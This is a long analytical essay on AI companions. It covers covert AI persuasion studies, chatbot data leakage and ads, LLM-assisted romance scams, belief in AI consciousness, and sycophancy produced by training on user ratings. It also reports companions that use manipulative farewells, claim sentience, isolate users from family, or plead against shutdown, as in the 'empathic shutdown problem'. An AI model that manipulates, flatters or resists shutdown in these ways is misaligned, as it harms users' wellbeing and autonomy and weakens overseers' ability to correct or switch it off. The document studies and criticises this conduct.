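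Warmth can even make an AI less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide on a flood-defence budget for an invented city, then had an AI argue against the experts' advice. A neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or explanations based on the participant's work or hobbies made it less persuasive, but adding both restored its persuasiveness. The warmth consisted of greetings, praise and emojis, which fall far short of rapport. People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, so a bond could still increase persuasion if it builds trust.

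In all of these experiments, people were talking to an AI they had only just met. Velez and colleagues studied something closer to a relationship by having 3,160 people use a specially built assistant for four weeks. They then secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Over eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

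The assistant had few opportunities to carry out its secret campaign. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of the participants, even though the researchers had added news stories and conversation starters about the economy. The participants it did reach changed their views only slightly, perhaps because a passing mention is not very persuasive. People who had trusted the assistant beforehand shifted more than the rest (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

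An AI companion might have more chances to influence its users' political views. Users expect it to have a character, so a political opinion needn't seem out of place. For example, Peggy, the AI character in the fictional phone service Morning Call, could bring up the pension vote at nine every morning.

People may also ask a companion for its opinion. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants with warm models scored 2.7 points higher on reliance (out of 100). This measure included acting on the AI's advice. Those who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher than those who debated policy. In an interview for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one user said that after her companion praised her habit of giving up when things got hard, she trusted it more and asked for its judgment more often. Familiarity can benefit even an ordinary adviser. In *Tailored to you*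 (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial with 992 people, closeness to an AI depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

Rapport probably does little to make each argument more convincing, but it may lead people to hear more arguments. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who already have AI companions and randomly assigning some of the companions to argue for a policy.

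### How far an election could move

A rough calculation shows how much the number of users matters:

shift in the vote = share of voters who use the AI × share of those users who have a persuasive conversation × shift per conversation

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. About 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship. If a fifth of them had such a conversation, and all were moved in the same direction, the vote would shift by 0.04 × 0.2 × 21 ≈ 0.17 points. About half of US adults use chatbots for any purpose, and the same calculation for them gives 2.1 points. Control of a popular general-purpose assistant therefore looks like a bigger political risk than control of a companion app, even if the companion app is somewhat better at persuading each user.

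Both figures are probably too high. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it. Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A provider could avoid this fading by waiting until the week before a vote to persuade people, and some elections are won by less than 0.17 points.

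Users might notice, though, since even the restrained campaign by Velez and colleagues made participants more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues also suggest independent audits, in which outsiders put the same questions to a chatbot over time and look for changes in its answers. Such audits would be harder with a companion that remembers its users, because it may answer an auditor differently than it would answer a user it has talked to for a year.

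Fair access to persuasive AI wouldn't remove the provider's power either. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if rival campaigns could all use the best systems, the providers could still decide which positions the systems will argue for.

### What advertisers, states and fraudsters could do

Within the first month, a user may tell an AI companion about a debt, a drinking problem and a quarrel with his boss. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and warm models raised that rating by another 2.5 points. Anyone who wants to influence such a user would want to know what he has disclosed and to persuade him through the companion.

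Some of what people tell chatbots already reaches other companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbot platforms and found that 21 passed conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine passed on users' exact prompts. Even without the conversation, a title such as "Coping after a miscarriage" can reveal sensitive information. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) studied nine prominent services and found that several sent out titles, prompts or screenshots, often with identifiers that could link them to a particular user.

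A failing company could also sell its records. In a personal blog post, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa reports that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories. The deal would reportedly depend on transferring the records without asking users again.

Chatbots have also begun to show ads. In August, Pogorelec's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's ads depended on the current conversation, not on past chats or stored memories. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), the news site 404 Media ran its own ads in October and found that advertisers could also target particular users by uploading email addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI replied that advertisers need at least 25,000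 matches to target people this way and can't see which individuals matched.

None of these cases involves a companion using what someone has confided to sell them something. But an experiment with ordinary chatbots suggests that selling through conversation would work. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers each chose an ebook to keep. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored in their own records, then promoted those books in different ways. The last column below shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

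| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By the same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot with instructions to persuade secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

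The disclosure labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, so a provider shouldn't rely on disclosure alone. Salvi and colleagues used chatbots that had no history with the participants, so they didn't test whether a trusted companion would sell more. People may also be easier to steer when they are choosing a novel than when they are choosing a mortgage.

A state could order a provider to slant its AI companions' opinions, and the slanted answers from DeepSeek-R1 show that this is technically easy. It could also order the provider to hand over what users have said about a protest, which stored conversations make possible. It is unknown whether either would work better through a companion than through an ordinary assistant.

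Fraudsters already use language models to build relationships. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks before steering them to a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds, many of them trafficked workers, and found that language models were widely used there. They also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, telling them that both were human when one was an AI. The volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for the human.

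The sample was tiny, and the AI was posing as a person, which a companion app usually doesn't do. Still, this is the most direct evidence that an AI can get people to comply with a request after a week of friendly conversation. Three widely used content filters detected none of the scam conversations, probably because friendly messages look harmless. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that loneliness can make people easier for an AI to manipulate. Scammers screen their targets for loneliness, which suggests they also think it makes people easier to manipulate. A fraudster could use leaked companion chats to find lonely people, or could run a companion app and target its users without screening them.

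### Belief that AI is conscious

Relationships with AI may also change what people believe about AI. After a month, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial who had used warm models believed more strongly that AI is conscious than those who had used cold ones, by 4.93 points out of 100. The questions covered whether AI in general is really conscious, is aware of itself, has emotions and can feel pleasure or pain, so the effect extended beyond the model each person had been talking to. Most participants still thought that AI isn't truly conscious, but those with warm models rated it 11 points higher on how conscious it seems.

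Among people who had only one session, the difference a month later was 0.88 points, which could be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that only repeated contact changes these beliefs, though this again rests on comparing two separate studies.

Some companions encourage the belief directly. In November 2026, Phillips asked several chatbots for *The Ticker Tape* whether they were human. A Character.AI character said yes, and one on the app Nastia said it wasn't quite human but felt "very much alive in here".

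### The empathic shutdown problem

People who believe that an AI can suffer may try to protect it. Knox and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot objected fearfully when some participants, chosen at random, went to switch it off. These participants left it on more often than the others, and many said they felt compassion for it. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine sought a lawyer for the company's chatbot LaMDA, which had reportedly expressed a fear of being turned off. Google dismissed him for disclosing confidential information as part of his campaign.

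Safety researchers have long asked whether a dangerous AI system would let people switch it off. Knox and colleagues add the empathic shutdown problem, in which people who feel for an AI companion might be unwilling to switch it off even if they believed it was dangerous. They compare this to families protecting a relative who has committed a crime. They also worry that sympathetic users might push to remove an AI's safety constraints, or divert money and activism from people and animals who need them.

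The robot experiment supports only part of this. Leaving Nao on put nobody in danger, so the participants gave up nothing by being kind to it. They might have chosen differently if the robot had been about to start a fire.

It also matters who can shut the companion down. A provider can shut down a companion on its own servers regardless of how users feel, although they may campaign to keep it, and Lemoine's case suggests that some of the provider's staff may side with them. Lange's objection doesn't apply if the companion runs on the user's own computer, but then only the user can switch it off, which makes the empathic shutdown problem worse.

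Attachment to AI companions could do harm even if the AI isn't dangerous. Knox and colleagues suggest that if many people refuse to give up companions that are only mildly bad for them, the total harm to society could be large.

### If the sympathy is right

Some AI systems might deserve protection, now or later. As Shevlin says, the consensus that current systems are unlikely to be conscious is unstable. If a future companion could suffer, a provider that trained it never to complain would hide its suffering from the people most likely to care. Knox and colleagues argue that companionship creates pressure to protect AI whether or not it deserves protection, but they take no position on whether AI has moral status.

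A companion's statements about its feelings can't settle whether it has any, since its provider could have trained it either to beg not to be shut down or to deny feeling anything.

Knox and colleagues recommend that AI companions normally be open about being software and avoid expressing fear, suffering or need. They consider an exception for designers who genuinely believe that their system has moral status, but this is risky because a company that profits from users' attachment has a motive to believe it. They also consider an exception for products that help people by giving them something to look after, such as an AI pet, as long as the benefit clearly outweighs the harm.

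One of their suggested lines for a companion is "I don't experience distress when offline". This is probably true of current systems, but stating it as fact implies more certainty than anyone has. If a Morning Call subscriber stays on the phone because she thinks Peggy gets lonely, Peggy could tell her that it's an AI, that most researchers doubt such systems feel anything, and that she needn't stay on the line for its sake. She could then hang up without guilt, and Peggy wouldn't have claimed to know whether it has feelings.

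To get better evidence of whether a companion could suffer, a provider could commission an outside review. Anthropic let Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems, assess Claude Opus 4 before its release. A provider could also decide in advance what danger would make it shut a companion down. It should give that decision to staff who don't use the companion for company. If the provider keeps a copy of the model and its memories, it can stop a dangerous companion immediately and reconsider later if new evidence suggests that the companion could suffer.

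## Choosing what the system is trained to do

A model's behaviour depends largely on what its training rewards, so a provider can write a careful policy on the kind of relationship its system should offer and still release a system that flatters people. If much of the reward comes from people's ratings of single conversations, the model can become warmer and more agreeable than anyone at the company intended.

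### How ratings shape a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. It starts with a model that can predict text and trains it to imitate good replies from people or other models. Next comes reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, roughly like this:

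score = a × correctness + b × safety + c × helpfulness + d × how much users like the reply

The weights, a to d, determine which quality wins when two of them conflict.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has resigned after a row with his manager. One reply calls him brave. Another sympathises but asks whether he could still withdraw the resignation. He is more likely to give the first reply a thumbs-up, and he rates it within seconds, long before he finds out whether he can pay the rent. Each rating changes the model only slightly, but a provider collects many ratings, so the small changes add up.

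Users' first impressions overstate how much they will go on liking warmth. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm models' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4 over twenty sessions, with the warm models losing 0.17 points per session and the cold ones gaining 0.19. If those rates had held, the gap would have closed after about six weeks of weekday chats, which is longer than the trial ran. A provider that trained only on first-session ratings would give warmth nearly three times as much weight as one that trained on ratings from a month later.

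The appeal of agreement may not wear off in the same way. In the three-week trial of sycophantic AI by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants' sense of being understood grew faster with the sycophantic model than with the neutral one, even though neither model remembered earlier chats. Participants also found the sycophantic model more helpful, whereas Kirk's participants found warm and cold models equally helpful. So a provider could avoid over-rewarding warmth by asking users how helpful a reply was, but training on their answers would still reward flattery.

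### Models have become warmer

Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21) across 100 models from 2023 to 2025. They also compared these models with the steered versions of Llama in their trial, and found that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama with λ at 0.28. The closest setting to this in the trial was 0.5, where attachment was highest.

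In one test, raising λ by 1 added about 2.4 points to Llama's score, so the difference between 0.28 and 0.5 corresponds to about half a point, or roughly six months of the trend. This estimate is rough because a different model did the scoring in that test. The analysis stops in 2025, so it can't show whether later models have closed the gap.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that models may have become so sociable because they are trained on short-term ratings. But some providers also wanted their models to be warm. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) quotes OpenAI's aim in 2025 of making its models "empathetic" and "engaging", and Anthropic's in 2024 of maintaining a "warm relationship" with users. We therefore can't tell from the trend alone how much of it is due to the ratings and how much to the providers' aims.

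### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in detail how it unintentionally made a model flatter its users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o. In training the update, it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

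OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, as people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. In its first statement, excerpted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

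OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The flattery was obvious enough that the company noticed it within days. If a model instead became slightly more agreeable with each of ten updates, it might please users every time without anyone noticing a problem. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a release.

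### Warmth, accuracy and flattery

Training for warmth can make a model less accurate even if nobody rewards agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors, particularly when the user sounded sad or stated a mistaken belief.

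| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

This is a bad pattern in a companion because people often confide in companions when they are sad. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models answer that the claim is a hoax, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

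Warmth does seem to be responsible for the loss of accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would not have revealed the problem, since four of the five warm models did about as well on them as the originals. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

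However, the warm replies included validating language, and a model that learns to validate people may well learn to agree with them too. The models date from 2024, and large providers may use more advanced training, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Morning Call's Peggy could say, "That sounds frightening. Coughing won't stop a heart attack, so please ring 999 now." Nobody yet knows how reliably such training would keep a model both warm and accurate.

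In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine being in a quarrel in which most readers had judged them to be in the wrong. Each person read a reply that either supported or challenged them, in either a friendly or a neutral tone. Support made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, while tone had no significant effect on either outcome. A provider therefore can't prevent these effects by giving a flattering model a more neutral tone.

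Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery is common. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of Reddit posts where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

In a live experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more balanced one. Those with the sycophantic model finished about one point more convinced that they were right, on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They still trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, and they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, according to the study's 2025 preprint. Training on such ratings would therefore reinforce the flattery.

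The "dependence" in the paper's title means this trust and willingness to return after one conversation, which is much weaker than emotional dependence. The three-week trial by Ibrahim's team provides better evidence of reliance, because participants shifted towards AI for advice.

### Removing engagement from the goals

The simplest change is to stop rewarding a model for how long people spend with it or how often they come back. A model that earns more reward for longer sessions could learn to make people feel guilty about leaving. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging personal AI agents by whether they benefit people over time, without counting engagement or dependence as success. The proposal is an untested framework.

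The provider may lose income, and it also loses information about the product's quality, because people tend to stop using a bad product. It could keep the thumbs-down to find faults and ignore the thumbs-up, since OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users may also give a thumbs-down to answers that are true but unwelcome.

Engagement can also influence a model after training. OpenAI has compared models before release partly by how a small number of people used them. If a provider trains five versions without rewarding engagement and then releases the one that people use most, it has still selected for engagement. To avoid this, it would have to exclude usage from its release decisions, or at least find out why usage rose before counting the rise as a success.

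### Collecting feedback after weeks

A provider could instead ask users what they think after a month, when the novelty has worn off. This would be slow compared with how often models can change, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year. It would also produce much less information. Someone who receives 200 replies in a month could rate each of them, but a single rating at the end wouldn't show which replies helped. People who had stopped using the system might not answer, which would make it look better than it was.

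The provider can train a few versions of the model, assign users to them at random and compare the results. It then doesn't have to work out which replies led to a good month. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* recommends similar long-term trials.

Waiting to ask users won't help if the provider asks the wrong question. Asking how much they would miss the system would reward attachment, which grew during Kirk's trial, and asking whether they feel understood would reward flattery. A survey about the model alone would also have missed the lower social satisfaction that Ibrahim's team found among people who used the sycophantic model. The provider should ask the man who resigned how his work and finances are going, as well as asking about the chatbot.

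### Adjusting warmth inside the model

A provider could set a product's warmth with a steering vector, as Kirk and colleagues did in their trial, and users would find the setting hard to override. When the steering strength, λ, was between −1 and 1, most scores on standard tests stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's. Sycophancy rose with warmth, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, so making a model less warm should also make it less sycophantic. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a small company renting a model may not have.

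A model that users can't override could be cruel to someone in need. Suppose the company has steered Peggy towards the cold end, and a Morning Call subscriber says that her husband died in the night. Peggy lists the steps for registering a death, and when the subscriber asks it to talk to her like a friend, it carries on with the list. Kirk's trial found a much milder harm of this kind. Among participants who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

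The company could have software detect distress and raise λ when someone needs comfort. But a widow who says "I'm fine, just tired" might still get the cold version, and users who noticed that the model was warmer to people in distress would have a reason to sound distressed. It might be better to separate the behaviours that Kirk's vector combines, for example by reducing the model's claims of lived experience and its self-disclosure but not its sympathy, though Kirk and colleagues didn't test this.

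### Letting users choose a tone

Some large providers already let people choose between a friendly tone and a more professional one. This choice is easy to offer and respects the autonomy of adults, some of whom find a chatty model irritating.

But people may choose on first impressions. When Ibrahim's team let people try three styles, a small majority preferred the sycophantic AI. The choice can also have larger effects than users expect. Over a month, warm models moved Kirk's participants 14 points on a 100-point scale towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool. A lonely user may pick the tone most likely to increase his attachment, and he can't tell this from a menu labelled "warm" or "professional".

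A safer design would let users choose how the model sounds but not how readily it agrees with them. If a "professional" setting changes only the tone, a user might trust it to be impartial even though it flatters him as much as before. In one of Cheng's experiments, advice from a sycophantic source had a stronger effect on people who thought the source was objective.

### Socioaffective alignment

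All of these options still require the provider to decide which of a user's preferences to serve. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that developers usually treat a person's preferences as stable and formed independently of the AI. In a long relationship, the AI's behaviour can change them:

preferences next month = f(preferences this month, the AI's behaviour this month)

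A model can then earn a high score either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. Kirk's later trial found that a month with a warm model changed what people wanted slightly, by making them more interested in AI companionship.

Socioaffective alignment means evaluating an AI system by how it behaves within the relationship it forms with its user, including how it changes the user's goals and judgment. "Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" identifies three problems for developers: balancing immediate and long-term wellbeing, protecting autonomy, and managing AI companionship alongside people's wish to keep their human relationships.

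Suppose a Morning Call subscriber says when she joins that she wants to see more of her son. Six months later she says she would rather talk to Peggy. She may have discovered what she enjoys, or Peggy may have influenced her by repeatedly agreeing that her son is selfish. The company can't tell which from what she says. A staff member could ask her about the change outside the calls, remind her of what she said at the start and let her decide which goal she wants to pursue.

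This approach costs more than the others, because the provider has to follow people's lives for months and store sensitive information about them. It also risks paternalism if the provider decides it knows better than the user, and it is vague enough that almost any company could claim to practise it. For now it is more useful for checking the other options than for training, since it makes the provider ask whether users are getting what they wanted before they met the AI.

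### What providers publish about their goals

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This promise is clearer than its earlier aim of being "engaging", but "non-beneficial" leaves room for judgment. OpenAI could count an hour with ChatGPT after a funeral as time well spent or as a sign of growing reliance. Comparing this promise with Anthropic's "warm relationship", an older aim about tone, wouldn't show which company now has the stricter policy on engagement.

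OpenAI's rules also let a model adapt its tone to the conversation without being asked, but it should depart from its usual standards of truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed to. This should allow ChatGPT to comfort a grieving user without agreeing with everything she says. Avoiding sycophancy is one of the defaults, which users and developers can generally override, so a company that builds a companion on OpenAI's models may be able to ask for more flattery, within OpenAI's safety limits.

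Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that the trained model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance at the time, but hadn't made this research part of its release process. It acknowledges that its models still don't fully follow the Spec, partly because they can learn unintended behaviour in training. In March 2026 it released a set of tests to check how well its models follow the Spec.

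OpenAI's Model Spec deliberately leaves out the details of how the company trains its models. Anyone judging a provider should therefore also ask which signals it rewarded in training, how heavily it weighted users' approval, and which measurements it used to decide on its last release.

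## Setting the rules of conversation

Training makes some replies more likely than others, but a provider still has to decide which replies it wants. It can write rules in advance for how the system should respond when a user says goodnight, mentions a friend or asks whether the system loves her. The provider can then train the model on these rules, put them in the model's standing instructions or enforce them with separate software. Instructions alone are probably the weakest option, because users may persuade the model to ignore them.

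Most of the usual advice is based on argument rather than testing. Ferrario and colleagues found little research connecting the effects of human-like cues to specific design guidance. The best-tested rule is about farewells. Several others seem never to have been tested, including one that is already law in some states.

### Disclosure and claims of feeling

An AI system should say it is an AI when a user first meets it, whenever someone sincerely asks, and whenever a user seems to believe otherwise. It shouldn't claim to have feelings, a body or a past. These rules are meant to stop people from confiding, spending money or making plans because of a false belief.

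In extreme cases the false belief is part of a delusion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that in all but one participant's logs, the chatbot claimed to feel emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. These conversations had gone badly wrong, so they don't show how often this happens to ordinary users. But a provider should test its rule after a declaration of love as well as in the first message, because a model that correctly says it's an AI at the start may later stop doing so.

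The rule needn't forbid small talk. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, says that ChatGPT is likely to answer "how are you doing?" with "I'm doing well", because that is ordinary politeness. The essay rules out giving ChatGPT a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death. This distinction is sensible, since few people will change their plans because a chatbot said it was well, but someone might stay up all night with one that said it was afraid.

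There is much more disagreement about repeating the disclosure. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, and New York and California already require regular ones. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, think that such reminders may be useless or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasons:

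- People in relationships with chatbots already know that the chatbot isn't human, and they become attached anyway.
- Many confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment.
- If the chatbot is the only thing that makes someone feel less alone, hearing that it isn't a person may make them feel lonelier.
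- In the worst case, a reminder could encourage someone to die in order to join the chatbot in its own reality. One young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message.

The first point is well supported, but it doesn't show that reminders do nothing. Someone reading in bed knows roughly how late it is but may still put the book down when a clock strikes one. The second is more speculative, because a user who already confides in a chatbot for this reason learns nothing new from the reminder. The fear about suicide rests on a single message, but it is serious enough that a provider shouldn't send automatic reminders to someone in crisis.

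Nobody seems to have tested the argument directly by randomly assigning companion users to receive reminders or not. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of disclosure. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Yin, Jia and Wakslak that AI can help people feel heard but that labelling it as AI weakens the effect. A label may therefore make the AI less comforting, but that doesn't show it makes users less dependent. Yun and colleagues had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion called Day, then revealed the goals it had been pursuing in each conversation. This empowered some participants and disenchanted others, who felt they had seen how the companion was controlled.

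Yun and colleagues recommend transparency on demand, which lets users find out what the system is doing whenever they want. For adults who clearly understand that they are talking to an AI, this seems better than a reminder on a timer. It won't help someone too deluded to ask, so the system also has to speak up when a user's words suggest confusion.

If a Morning Call subscriber asks Peggy whether it loves her, a good reply would be "I'm an AI, and there's no good reason to think I can love anyone. You sound low today, though. What's happened?" A bad reply would be "Of course I do. I've been thinking about you all morning." It would be nearly as bad for Peggy to announce "Reminder: I am an AI" while the subscriber was describing her husband's last week in hospital.

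### Farewells

When someone says goodbye, the system should say goodbye back and stop. It shouldn't ask a question, hint at something interesting or suggest that it will be lonely. This rule protects people's ability to leave when they choose, which matters most for those who already find leaving hard.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the farewell were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation,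 and none of its replies were manipulative.

They then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

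| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refusing to let the user go | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
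| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The apps also ignored the goodbye in 3.2% of the manipulative replies, but the experiments didn't test this tactic. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.

All five tactics kept people talking longer than an ordinary farewell did. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", fits the number of messages, but the time people spent rose about sixfold at most. The most effective tactic kept people for an extra minute and a half.

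The tactics kept people talking for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint worked by making them curious, and the other tactics worked partly by making them angry enough to answer back. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued. In these, 75% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. One participant assured Jessie that "You have been more than enough" after it said it feared being left alone again.

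Market pressure is least likely to discourage the hint. It kept people in the conversation longest, yet those who read it were no more inclined to abandon the app than those who read an ordinary farewell. Claims of need were much less effective and put people off, so a company that cared only about profit might drop them and keep the hints. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on much of a relationship.

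These experiments may underestimate the effect of guilt. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept people talking, but their participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion every night for a year might find "Please don't leave, I need you" much harder to ignore. The audit has a similar limitation because it used new accounts or fresh conversations. It also doesn't show why the apps replied as they did. A companion may have learned to be clingy from romantic fiction in its training data, without anyone at the company intending it. The provider is still responsible for fixing it, and Flourish shows that a companion can do without these replies.

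The rule covers only the minority of people who say goodbye. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% included a farewell, but more than half of the longest ones did, so the rule protects heavy users best.

An AI system can be warm and still let people go. The ordinary farewell in the first experiment was "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day", and people left soon after it. In Kirk's trial, the coldest model was the most likely to leave people feeling worse after they said goodbye.

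When a subscriber tells Peggy she is going to bed, "Sleep well, Joan" is enough. "Before you go, there's something I've been meaning to tell you about your sister" is manipulative because it withholds information to keep her talking. Peggy should say more than goodnight in two cases. If the goodbye might mean suicide, it needs a crisis reply. If Joan is about to leave a task unfinished, Peggy should tell her, as long as it gives her the whole fact at once, as in "Your prescription request hasn't gone through yet. Shall I send it?"

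### When the user mentions other people

An AI companion should treat the user's friends and family as a good part of the user's life unless there is reason to think otherwise, and should never compete with them. Knox and colleagues use the term "high attachment anxiety" for a companion that complains when the user is away, demands reassurance and reacts badly to the mention of other people. Users of such a companion might see less of their friends to keep it happy, or come to think that jealousy is normal in a relationship.

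The best-known example of a chatbot discouraging a user's other relationships is an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the journalist Kevin Roose that he and his wife didn't love each other and that he was in love with the chatbot. A Replika user reported that his companion had said several times that it preferred him not to date anyone else. Chatbots can also isolate people by saying things that sound more like sympathy. According to the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, ChatGPT told him that his brother had met only the version of him that he let his brother see, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend.

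These cases show that chatbots sometimes behave this way, but not how often. Nobody has measured how much less people see their friends as a result, and assigning people to a jealous chatbot for months to find out would be unethical. The case for the rule doesn't need such a trial, though, because users would lose no obvious benefit if chatbots stopped acting jealous.

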